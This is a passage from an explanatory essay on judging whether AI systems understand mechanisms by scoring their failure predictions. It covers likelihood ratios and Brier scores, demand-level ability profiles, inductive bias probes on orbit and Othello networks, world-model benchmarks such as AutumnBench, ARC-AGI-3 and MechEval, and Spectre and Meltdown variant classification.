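The last row comes from counting the possible choices. There are 77,520 ways to choose 7 pumps from 20, and 344 of them include at least six of the eight pumps that fail. A random choice would include 2.8 failing pumps on average.

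So the AI did much better than chance, and the control's result could easily be luck. But this is not strong evidence that the AI did better than the control. Only the pumps on which they disagreed help to compare them, and there may have been as few as four. In that case the AI was right about all four, which would happen 1 time in 16 if a coin toss decided which was right about each one. If they disagreed about eight, the AI was right about six and the control about two, and coin tosses would favour the AI at least that strongly about 14% of the time.

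An examiner can get more information from the same number of measurements by collecting both sets of predictions first and then measuring only systems on which they differ. These might include mountain pumps, hot-water pumps and pumps at the bottom of deep wells. Choosing systems this way makes the test more severe in Mayo's sense, because an AI that only matches instances would probably do badly on it. But the results will not show how often the AI is right in general, so someone who plans to rely on it also needs to test it on a random sample of the systems they will use it for.

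### How much a result should change someone's mind

Suppose the examiner tests ten pumps on which the AI and the control disagree, and the AI is right about seven. To interpret this result, the examiner needs to estimate how often the AI would be right if it understood pumps, and how often it would be right if it only matched instances.

An AI that understands pumps might be right 80% of the time, with the errors coming from leaks and other facts it did not know. An AI that matches instances in a different way from the control will sometimes disagree with it too. If the control is usually a good guide, the AI will usually be wrong when they disagree, so 30% may be a reasonable guess. The likelihood ratio compares how probable seven right and three wrong answers are on each assumption:

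(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / (0.3⁷ × 0.7³) ≈ 22

The result is about 22 times as probable if the AI understands pumps as if it doesn't. If the examiner had put the odds that it does at 1 to 4, they should now put them at about 22 to 4, which raises the probability from 20% to about 85%.

The seven correct predictions are an observation, but the two hit rates and the starting odds are guesses. Changing just the hit rate for instance matching makes a large difference:

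| Hit rate expected from instance matching | Likelihood ratio | Odds that the AI understands pumps |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22 | 5.6 to 1 |
| 40% | 4.7 | 1.2 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1 to 2.3 |

With a hit rate of 50%, the examiner should still think the AI probably does not understand pumps. It is therefore worth measuring the hit rate instead of guessing it, for example by running several other matching methods on the same ten pumps. The calculation also assumes that the ten results are independent. If all ten pumps are at the same mine, the AI may be right about most of them for a single reason, and the evidence is much weaker than the formula implies.

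### Predictions given as probabilities

An AI may say that a pump has an 80% chance of failing instead of simply predicting that it will fail. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how good such predictions are:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of systems, pᵢ is the predicted probability that system i will fail, and oᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. For the 20 pumps, of which 8 failed, some possible forecasts would score as follows:

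| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 100% for every pump | 0.60 |
| 40% for every pump | 0.24 |
| The control, giving 80% to its seven predicted failures and 20% to the rest | 0.25 |
| The control, giving 60% and 30% instead | 0.22 |
| The AI, giving 80% and 20% | 0.13 |

The control scores slightly worse than the base rate when it is too confident and slightly better when it is less confident. Honest forecasts also score better on average. If a pump has a 70% chance of failing, a forecast of 70% will average 0.21, while a forecast of 100% will average a worse 0.30.

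A Brier score means little without another forecast's score on the same systems for comparison. If only 1% of pumps fail, a forecast of 1% for every pump scores about 0.01. That score looks excellent, but the forecast identifies none of the pumps that will fail.

### Predicting where language models fail

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a way to predict which questions a language model will get wrong. They rate each question's demands and each model's abilities on the same scales.

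Of the 18 scales, eleven are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would take to answer it. Levels run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, each step up should cut the share of people who could answer to about a tenth. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

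GPT-4o used written descriptions of the levels to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus. Fifteen language models then answered all the questions.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right. To estimate it, the researchers used only questions that did not demand a higher level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding more of the hardest questions to the test would lower that percentage but would not change the ability estimate.

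The two profiles can explain a failure as well as predict it. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four abilities, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2.

For their main predictions, the researchers trained a separate program, called an assessor, for each language model instead of comparing profiles in this way. Each assessor used a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, to learn which combinations of demands the model could handle. The researchers compared the assessors with two black-box predictors, whose reasons are hard to interpret. One was a smaller Llama model fine-tuned to predict success from the full text of the question. The other was a random forest that used word embeddings, lists of numbers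 that represent the meanings of words.

They compared the predictors by AUC because accuracy would have been misleading. The weakest model, Babbage-002, was right only 10% of the time, so always predicting failure would be 90% accurate but have an AUC of only 0.5.

The averages below give more weight to the more capable language models:

| Questions in the test | Demand levels | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
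|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From tasks left out of training | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From benchmarks left out of training | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

On familiar tasks, the demand levels ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama. Their advantage appeared on new tasks and grew on new benchmarks, where the word embeddings did slightly worse than guessing. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts, features that go with success on some benchmarks but not on others. The probabilities based on demand levels were also more reliable. On new benchmarks, they differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two methods.

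Transfer was weaker for models that reason at length before answering. For OpenAI's o1, the AUC fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, while for GPT-4o it fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. One explanation from Zhou and colleagues is that the battery had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. This is probably a bigger problem for the leading models of late 2026, which are much more capable than o1.

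### Later work on ability profiles

*Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026). According to the article, the study resolves a dispute about whether AI can reason, because the studies that disagreed had used tests with very different demands. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary named after the method, notes that the same model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one.

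Microsoft also reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUC is not the same as accuracy. On new tasks, GPT-4o's AUC in the 2025 paper was 0.85.

Later papers have used the ratings and extended the method, and at least one of these papers is by some of the same researchers. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the demand levels to estimate the risk of an error before a model answers. In *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) profiled six AI systems on a different set of 18 abilities. They checked that the method could recover the abilities of simulated agents and then asked 410 employees which abilities mattered most in their work.

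Prunty and colleagues' results show which systems best suit which kinds of work, but they do not predict failures. The employees rated how important each ability was, not what level of it the work required, so the scores cannot show whether a system falls short. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores to choose what to try first. They also argue that an AI that fails systematically can be more useful than a more accurate one that fails unpredictably, because people can plan for failures they expect.

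### Whether a profile is an account of a mechanism

Prunty and colleagues compare an ability profile to knowing that an athlete can jump two metres. Someone who knows this can predict that the athlete will fail at three metres, which they could not do if they knew only that the athlete had cleared 85% of past attempts. But the two-metre figure does not explain how the athlete's muscles and technique produce the jump. An ability profile likewise describes what a language model can do, not the parts and dependencies that produce its answers, so it is not an account of a mechanism in the sense used here.

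Saying that a model failed because its ability was too low does more than restate its record, even though ability is defined as the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The demand levels helped with new benchmarks, where a restatement of the record would not have, so they must capture something about what makes questions hard for these models.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an important part of what they can predict comes from a question's length, unfamiliarity and guessability, which have little to do with ability. The assessor is also much like a matching control. It predicts success on a new question from the model's results on questions with similar demands, although it measures similarity on scales that people chose for their relevance to thinking and knowledge. Its success is better evidence that the researchers chose useful scales than that the assessor understands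 language models.

An assessor could also fit the results with a pattern that makes no sense as a description of ability. *Beyond the high score* (2025) gives the example of an assessor learning that a system succeeds when demands are low or high but not when they are in between. Capabilities rarely work like that, so such a pattern would be suspicious even if the predictions were accurate.

The predictions also leave out what the error will be, which a scorable failure prediction should include. They give only the probability that an answer will be wrong. The tasks and benchmarks were new, but each assessor had already learned from thousands of its language model's earlier answers. This is like predicting how a familiar pump will behave at a new altitude, which is easier than predicting how an untested pump will behave.

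Zhou and colleagues describe their explanations as causal and suggest that people could use them to work out what would happen if a question were less demanding or a model more capable. If they can, the profiles are explanatory to some degree by Woodward's criterion, like the rule that relates a plant's height to water and fertiliser. But good predictions on existing questions do not show that the profiles can be used this way, because hard questions differ from easy ones in many ways at once. Researchers could test this by rewriting questions to change one demand while keeping the others fixed, and predicting in advance the level at which each model will start to fail.

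## Models that predict a world, tested on new tasks within it

Some networks learn only to predict what comes next, such as a planet's next position or the next move in a game. Such a network may have learned the mechanism behind what it predicts, but that knowledge is implicit in its behaviour, so an examiner can't read it directly. The examiner can instead give the network a new task that depends on the same mechanism and look at its mistakes.

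An examiner needs a new task to tell whether a network that predicts planets' orbits has learned the force behind them. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of orbits, while Newton's explain them by a force that also governs tides and falling apples. A network that had found something like Kepler's laws could predict orbits as well as one that had found Newton's, but it would answer questions about the force incorrectly.

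### The inductive bias probe

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general method, the inductive bias probe. It uses the rules a network learns from only a few examples to identify which features the network relies on.

The examiner first decides what the network ought to have learned, in the form of a function φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). In a board game, x is the list of moves so far and φ(x) is the resulting position on the board. The probe then has five steps:

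1. Give each state an answer of 0 or 1 at random, and make a small set of examples from these answers. Two inputs that lead to the same state always have the same answer.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on the examples.
3. Have the copy predict the answers for other inputs.
4. Repeat this with new random answers and a fresh copy. Vafa and colleagues used 100 sets of 100 examples.
5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs across all the copies.

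The examiner does not mark the predictions right or wrong, because the answer for a state that is missing from the examples could be either. What matters is whether the copies treat equal states alike and different states differently:

R-IB = E[1(m_D(Xᵢ), m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) = φ(Xⱼ)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m_D(Xᵢ), m_D(Xⱼ)) | φ(Xᵢ) ≠ φ(Xⱼ)]

D is a set of examples, and m_D is the copy fine-tuned on it. The function 1(·,·) is 1 if the two predictions are equal and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over pairs of inputs and sets of examples. R-IB, the inductive bias towards respecting state, is how often a copy gives the same answer to two inputs in the same state. D-IB, the bias towards distinguishing state, is how often a copy gives different answers to two inputs in different states.

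In an invented example, a counter starts on the first square of a row, and the state is the square it ends on.

| Moves | Final square | Last move |
|---|---|---|
| right, stay | 2 | stay |
| stay, right | 2 | right |
| right, right, stay | 3 | stay |
| right, right | 3 | right |

Suppose four sets of examples cover every combination of answers for squares 2 and 3. One network keeps track of the square. Another looks only at the last move, and its four copies learn every combination of answers for "stay" and "right". A third always answers 0.

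| What the network goes by | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
| The square | 1 | 0.5 |
| The last move | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0 |

The first network's D-IB is only 0.5 because the two squares have the same answer in half of the sets. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is what an uninformative network would get. They need both because a network that ignores states, like the third one, can still get a perfect score on the measure of respecting them.

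They ran the probe on a similar task with five squares. All five types of network they trained learned to predict only legal moves. But a transformer, the design behind most language models, scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB, while an LSTM, an older design, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

### Orbits without gravity

In the main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had not seen, its R² was above 0.9999, meaning its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions.

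Under Newton's laws, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and velocities of its bodies. A version of the probe for continuous answers found little bias towards this state. The fine-tuned copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself, using the sizes of the forces in about 10,000 systems. Newton's law gives the force as F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. To find out what law the network's predictions followed, the researchers applied symbolic regression to five samples of them. This method searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers.

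| Sample | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had many separate heuristics instead of one law of gravity.

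The table is strong evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law. It is weaker evidence that the network used a different law for each sample, because the five samples were drawn at random from the same test systems. If no short formula fits the predictions well, symbolic regression may return a different poorly fitting formula for each sample.

To check that the task was possible, the researchers made the same predictions with a method that had access to the true state. It found the two most similar states among the training examples and used their forces. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from these predictions in all five samples. But this method only matches instances, and it got the forces right because it compared cases by the right features. A correct formula extracted from a system's predictions therefore does not prove that the system did more than match similar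 cases.

Vafa and colleagues also tested three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the size of the force at the rest. The models were not told that the numbers were forces. Their training text had included plenty of physics, but most of their answers were poor, and none of the formulas extracted from those answers was Newton's law of gravitation. The test covered only five solar systems.

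### Boards with the same legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the move lists of 20 million games, and the transformer's top prediction for the next move was legal 99.9% of the time. On the probe, with the board as the state, this transformer scored 0.70 for R-IB and 0.62 for D-IB. A transformer not trained on any games scored 0.71 and 0.84 after the same fine-tuning.

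The trained networks seem to have grouped boards by their legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. The other four types of network showed the same pattern. This grouping is natural for a network trained only to predict the next move, and it suggests that the network will have trouble with questions about discs that do not affect the legal moves.

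However, the trained transformer was much better than the untrained one at learning to answer such questions. After fine-tuning, it could tell which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. It must have learned something useful about the board that its probe scores did not reflect. Still, networks with better probe scores tended to do better on three tasks of this kind, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97.

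### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the orbit result to how the network learned and shows that three changes affect the result.

The first concerns coordinates. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with an unrelated list of random numbers for each bin, so it had to learn from the data that neighbouring bins are close together in space. It learned this only roughly, and Liu and colleagues got an R² of 0.86 when they tried to read the coordinates from its representations of the bins. A network with such imprecise coordinates cannot work out distances accurately, let alone forces, so they gave their own networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

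This created a new problem, because small errors grew quickly when a network used its own predictions as input. The second change added random noise to the positions during training, so the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs.

The third change was to limit how far back the network could look. Under Newton's laws, a planet's next position depends only on its last two positions and its acceleration a, if the time step Δt is short:

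next ≈ 2 × current − previous + a × Δt²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units that make the acceleration 1/r², and the time step is 0.2. If its last two positions were (0.9801, −0.1987) and (1, 0), the acceleration is (−1, 0) and the formula gives (0.9799, 0.1987) for the next position. The true position is (0.9801, 0.1987). A network that can see the last 100 positions could instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it.

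Liu and colleagues trained networks of both kinds and tested how well they could read different quantities from the networks' internal activity. The table gives the R² values.

| Positions the network could see | Force on the planet | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |

So the network with the long view was more like Kepler, and the one with the short view was more like Newton. The Keplerian network made more accurate long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. As with LOOK-UP and EQUATION, the system with the shallower account scored better on familiar cases.

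These results show that an ordinary transformer can learn to represent the force if the training favours it. They do not show that it has learned Newton's law in general, because the sun had the same mass in every simulation and the network could not learn how the force depends on it. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks, and they only speculate that a Newtonian network would cope better with unfamiliar systems. Knocking a planet into a new orbit halfway through a simulation would be one way to test this. A network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions should be wrong for many steps afterwards, while one that uses only the last two should recover almost at once.

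### Whether the probe damages what it measures

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Observer Effect in World Models* that the fine-tuning changes the network so much that it can destroy the knowledge an examiner is looking for.

They repeated the orbit experiment but left the network unchanged and trained only a linear readout, s = Wh + b, where h is the network's internal activity, s is the estimated force, and W and b are numbers fitted to training examples. A readout this simple can compute little on its own, so most of what it finds must already be in the network. They tested the readout on 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data.

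| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readout from the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear readout from the unchanged network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the network's internal activity contained less information about the planet's speed and its distance from the star. Internò and colleagues attribute this loss to narrow fine-tuning data in which every star had the same mass. Narrow data may explain the poor results when Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network on our own solar system, but not the formulas in their table, which came from a network fine-tuned on thousands of systems whose stars had different masses.

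Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it was before. In a simulation of exploding stars, the networks predicted badly, and the linear readout recovered almost no information about the gas's energy (a correlation of 0.21). Fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the networks the task.

The two replies differ less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.91 corresponds to an R² of about 0.83, which is lower than the R² of 0.9 for the force that Liu and colleagues describe as only partial. The formula that Internò and colleagues extracted from their readout is also partial, because it contains the correct 1/r² term but adds a leftover expression instead of multiplying by the masses.

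Vafa and colleagues' result still matters to anyone who plans to adapt such a network, because it shows that the network did not extend a few known forces to new cases as Newton's law would. The network may still have had some information about forces beforehand, and the linear readout is good evidence that it did. But the readout cannot show that the network used this information to predict orbits. The chest X-ray network also contained information about collapsed lungs while relying mainly on drains. Researchers could test whether the orbit network used its information about forces by altering the distance encoded inside it and checking whether the predicted orbit changes as Newton's law requires.

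### Exploring a world before the test

The networks described so far learned from records that someone else had collected, but an agent can also learn how a world works by acting in it. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces WorldTest, a test of this kind of learning. The agent first explores a world with no goal or reward, and can reset it as often as it likes. When the agent is ready, it gets a new task in the same world or an altered version of it. The score depends only on what the agent does, so people and AI systems can take the same test.

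AutumnBench is their first set of such tests. It has 43 small worlds made of coloured squares, including simulations of growing plants and sandcastles and a version of the game Nim. Each world comes with three tests:

- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with some squares hidden and chooses which of six patches completes the last frame.
- In change detection, one of the rules changes partway through, and the agent has to identify the first step that was impossible under the old rules.
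- In planning, the agent has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without resetting.

Of these tasks, change detection is the closest to predicting failures, because an agent can spot an impossible event only if it knows what the old rules exclude. Each changed world is only partly new, since it is an altered version of one the agent has explored.

Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and several language models. People scored 90.2%, OpenAI's o3 scored 27.5%, and Claude Opus 4.6, which they added later, scored 39.9%. Both models are well behind the best ones available in late 2026.

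For the human figure, the researchers took the 80th percentile of about 20 attempts at each problem, rather than the average, to allow for participants who made little effort. A problem marked simply right or wrong therefore counts as solved even if only a quarter of the people solved it.

Some of the models' scores are also less impressive than they look. Opus 4.6 scored 55.8% on planning, but an agent that acted at random reached the goal within 1,000 steps about 40% of the time. On change detection, Opus 4.6 scored 19.8%, but the scoring rule gives even an extremely late answer about 0.2 credit. Acting at random for 1,000 steps triggers the change 80% of the time, so a random agent that always named the last step would score at least 16%.

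A program that had the exact rules of every world still scored lower than people on all three tests, so knowing the rules perfectly did not guarantee a good score. Some of the worlds involve chance, and the program searched only ten moves ahead when planning.

People explored differently from the models. Resets made up about an eighth of the different actions people tried, and waiting another eighth, while the two together made up less than 7% for every model. After a reset, people often repeated much of what they had just done, as an experimenter does to see the effect of a single change. The models also tended to stick to the rules they had worked out while exploring, even when the test contradicted those rules. Warrier and colleagues suspect these habits explain part of the gap, but they did not test this by changing how the models explore.

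### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a larger benchmark of the same general kind. Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and players get no instructions, so they have to discover the rules and the goal. Later levels use the same rules in new layouts and sometimes add new rules. The score depends on how many levels an agent completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

AI systems went from almost no success to perfect scores during 2026. ARC Prize reported the spring scores in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July record in *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores in *Results*.

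| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of the rise came from the software that connects a model to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between moves and condensed long records. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score also required the adapter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first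 level with the official software, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with the two settings enabled. Some of the early scores may therefore have been low because models forgot what they had discovered, not because they had failed to discover it.

Much smaller systems also did well. The winning entry in a competition for systems that run offline on limited hardware scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. The entry's agents test guesses about a game's rules with a few actions at a time, then record the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. An examiner can compare these files with how the agents play.

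A high score shows that a system can learn a new game and apply that knowledge to new layouts. It is less clear whether the system worked out the rules from scratch or recognised them from other games. To investigate this, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, recorded people thinking aloud as they played and compared what they said with the written reasoning of language models. They listed 354 rules across the 25 public games and looked for cases in which a player correctly identified a rule before it first took effect.

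People correctly predicted events they had not yet seen in that game for 4.0% of the rules, and the models did so for between 7.3% and 11.3%, depending on the system. The models may have scored higher partly because they wrote down more of their thoughts, and both groups drew on games they already knew. One model recognised a game as a form of Lights Out, an electronic puzzle, and another compared a game to peg solitaire. The researchers suggest that future tests should include rules that contradict what players expect from familiar games, so that relying on recognition alone would mislead them.

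### How often a system must see a rule

A system's score on a whole game depends on exploring, guessing the goal and planning, as well as on learning the rules. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, measure rule learning separately with a test called MechEval. The test covers 69 rules in 20 of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. For each rule, it counts how many times a system has to see the rule take effect (each time is an "exposure") before it can predict the result.

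The system watches recordings of people playing and predicts each frame before seeing it. Onoda and colleagues score only the cells that each rule changes, which they identify from the games' program code. Scoring the whole frame would be useless, because copying the previous frame gets 98.8% of the cells right.

They count a rule as learned once the system's average accuracy on it, over all exposures so far, reaches 70% and stays there. Suppose a system gets 0%, 40%, 80%, 100%, 100% and 100% of the changed cells right on its first six exposures. Its average after each exposure is 0%, 20%, 40%, 55%, 64% and 70%, so it reaches the standard on the sixth.

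WARC is a network that first trains on other games, then adjusts itself after every frame of the new one. It learned only about a fifth of the rules within ten exposures, half within 36, and 62% within 100. Without adjustment during the new game, it failed to learn 95.7% of the rules. A version that had not trained on other games failed to learn 75.8%.

MechEval includes a matching control, which predicts each cell by looking up earlier cases in which the same type of action was taken and the cell and its neighbours looked the same. Within 100 exposures, WARC learned more than twice as many rules as this control or any other method tested, including the language model Qwen3.8-Flash.

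They also checked how far each learned rule extended. After WARC had seen a rule a certain number of times in one recording, they stopped it from learning and had it predict the effects of the same rule in other recordings of the game. It correctly predicted many moves and clicks it had never seen, which it could not have done from memory alone. But it was better at predicting a familiar move from a new position than a move in a new direction, and better with a familiar object in a new place than with a new object. Someone who knew the rule "the arrow keys move the player one step" could predict a move in a new direction just as easily. The pattern suggests that what WARC learned was tied to particular directions and objects, and indicates that its next failures will involve new ones.

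Predicting the rules well does not guarantee good play. When Onoda and colleagues combined WARC with a simple program for exploring the games, the program's score rose only from 0.17 to 0.52 out of 100. When they replaced WARC with a perfect predictor of the next frame, the program still scored only 1.44 and completed no levels in four of the 20 games.

### Scoring the law itself

In other tests, an AI must state the law it has discovered, so the examiner can judge the account directly. NewtonBench scores the formula agents give after experimenting on simulated systems that obey altered versions of known physical laws. The Model Discovery Agent's models are judged by whether they correctly predict the effects of new interventions. EurekaBench evaluates what can be derived from the law.

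These scores can conflict, as an invented example shows. In a simulated universe, gravity weakens with the cube of the distance, so F = k/r³. An agent measures the force at distances between 1 and 2 and concludes that F = k/r^2.9.

This formula is wrong under a strict comparison of formulas, but it looks nearly right when judged by its forecasts of the force, which are off by at most 7% in the range the agent studied. At a distance of 100, far outside that range, the error is only 58%, while the force has fallen to a millionth of its value at a distance of 1.

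But the two laws have very different consequences for planets. After a slight push, a planet stays close to its old orbit if the exponent is less than 3, but can spiral into its sun or away from it if the exponent is exactly 3. Someone using the agent's law would wrongly expect the disturbed planet to stay near its old orbit. Forecasts could also reveal the mistake, but only if the examiner thought to disturb a planet and track its orbit for long enough.

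Scoring by derivation can also miss errors. The stability of the orbits depends on the exponent and not on k, so an agent with the right exponent would answer correctly even if its value for k were ten times too large. A single forecast of the force would expose that error. An agent with the right law may also answer incorrectly because it made a mistake in the algebra, in which case the score measures its mathematical skill.

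A correct formula can also hide problems. The agent may have remembered it from a textbook, or may be unable to apply it, like the language models that could define a rhyme scheme but not follow it. Comparing formulas also treats k/r^2.9 as no better than a wild guess, although it would be useful for many purposes. Scoring forecasts gives credit for nearly right answers, but it can also reward a collection of heuristics that imitates the law in the cases the examiner tests.

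## Known software flaws as predictions about other software

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do things its owner has not allowed, such as reveal private data. Developers fix it with a code change called a patch. The root cause is the mistake that makes the flaw possible, and it may be far from the line where the program crashes. Security researchers often start from a known vulnerability and look for flaws in other code with the same root cause. They call this search variant analysis and the related flaws vulnerability variants.

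Suppose a mail program copies each sender's name into a space for 64 characters without checking its length, so a longer name overwrites other data and the program crashes. Someone who only remembers this case might search other programs for the same lines of code. Someone who understands the cause can predict that a calendar program with different code will crash on long event titles if it also copies them into a fixed-size space without a check. They can also predict that a third program with the same copying line will not crash, because it shortens all names beforehand.

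Predictions like these come close to the ideal test. They are specific enough to score, and if nobody has found the flaw before, the answer is not in any training data. A reproducible crash then proves that the flaw exists.

Failing to produce a crash is much weaker evidence than producing one, because the tester may not have tried the right input. But even a crash doesn't show that the predictor identified the right cause. The predictor usually reads the new program's code, which is fair because it needs to know the program's parts. But if it can also run the program without limit, it may find the flaw by trial and error.

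### A classification of processor flaws

Spectre and Meltdown, two kinds of processor flaw that human researchers disclosed in 2018, are among the best examples. Processors save time by working ahead. When a program reaches a fork, the processor predicts which way it will go and starts on that path. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results. In both kinds of flaw, the discarded work leaves traces that can reveal secrets, such as changes to what is in the cache, a small and fast memory.

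More variants soon followed, with confusing names. *A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses* (Canella, Van Bulck and colleagues, 2018) classified them by the reason the processor discards work, which is a wrong prediction in Spectre and a fault in Meltdown. An instruction can cause a fault by trying to read forbidden memory, for example, and in Meltdown the processor briefly carries on with the data anyway.

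They divided Spectre further by which of the processor's predictors goes wrong. Three of the predictors learn from past behaviour and can therefore learn the wrong thing. The misleading experience can come from the same program or another one, and from the same fork or another one that the predictor confuses with it. That makes four routes for each of the three predictors, or 12 combinations for each maker's chips. Researchers had already shown that some of these worked. Canella and colleagues, who published the final version in 2019, tested the others:

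| Chips | Untested combinations | Leaked data | No leak found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| ARM | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| AMD | 10 | 8 | 2 |

Sixteen of the 22 empty places in the classification contained a real flaw, which is good evidence that the classification showed where to look. It is weaker evidence that the researchers could tell vulnerable combinations from safe ones, because guessing that all 22 were vulnerable would also have been right 73% of the time. The results are not independent either, since a single fact about how a predictor works can determine whether several combinations are vulnerable.

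Canella and colleagues explained the six failures only after the tests. They suggested, for example, that ARM and AMD chips may use a different part of a fork's address to identify the fork, and they encouraged others to investigate.

"A Systematic Evaluation of Transient Execution Attacks and Defenses" divided Meltdown by the type of fault and found two overlooked types that leaked data. One involved Intel's memory protection keys, which let a program restrict access to parts of its own memory. The other involved instructions that check whether a position in a list is valid. This second type also leaked data on AMD chips, which people had assumed were immune to Meltdown.

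Six other types of fault showed no leak. After a division by zero, the processor continued with the value zero, which revealed nothing secret. In several of the other cases, the researchers suspected that the chip detects the fault before it starts any work that depends on the data. They warned that their experiments might have missed some leaks, and they had missed at least one involving segment limits, which confine a program to a section of memory. *The Evolution of Transient-Execution Attacks* (Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss, 2020) reports that Xiao and colleagues later found a Meltdown variant on AMD chips that bypasses these limits.

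Knowing the causes also helps predict which defences will fail. A defence that only hides traces in the cache does not remove the cause, so secrets can still leak through other traces. Canella and colleagues also found that several Meltdown variants still worked on fully patched computers. The patches stopped only the variants that crossed privilege levels, such as from an ordinary program to the core of the operating system.

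*SoK* (2021), a survey of software defences against Spectre, uses the classification's names. Canella, Khasawneh and Gruss conclude that researchers increasingly rely on a systematic view of the causes to discover new variants.

### Detectors that match patterns

Other tools learn to recognise flawed code from examples. Developers fine-tune a network on thousands of functions (the named blocks that make up a program), each labelled as vulnerable or not. The network then labels new functions.

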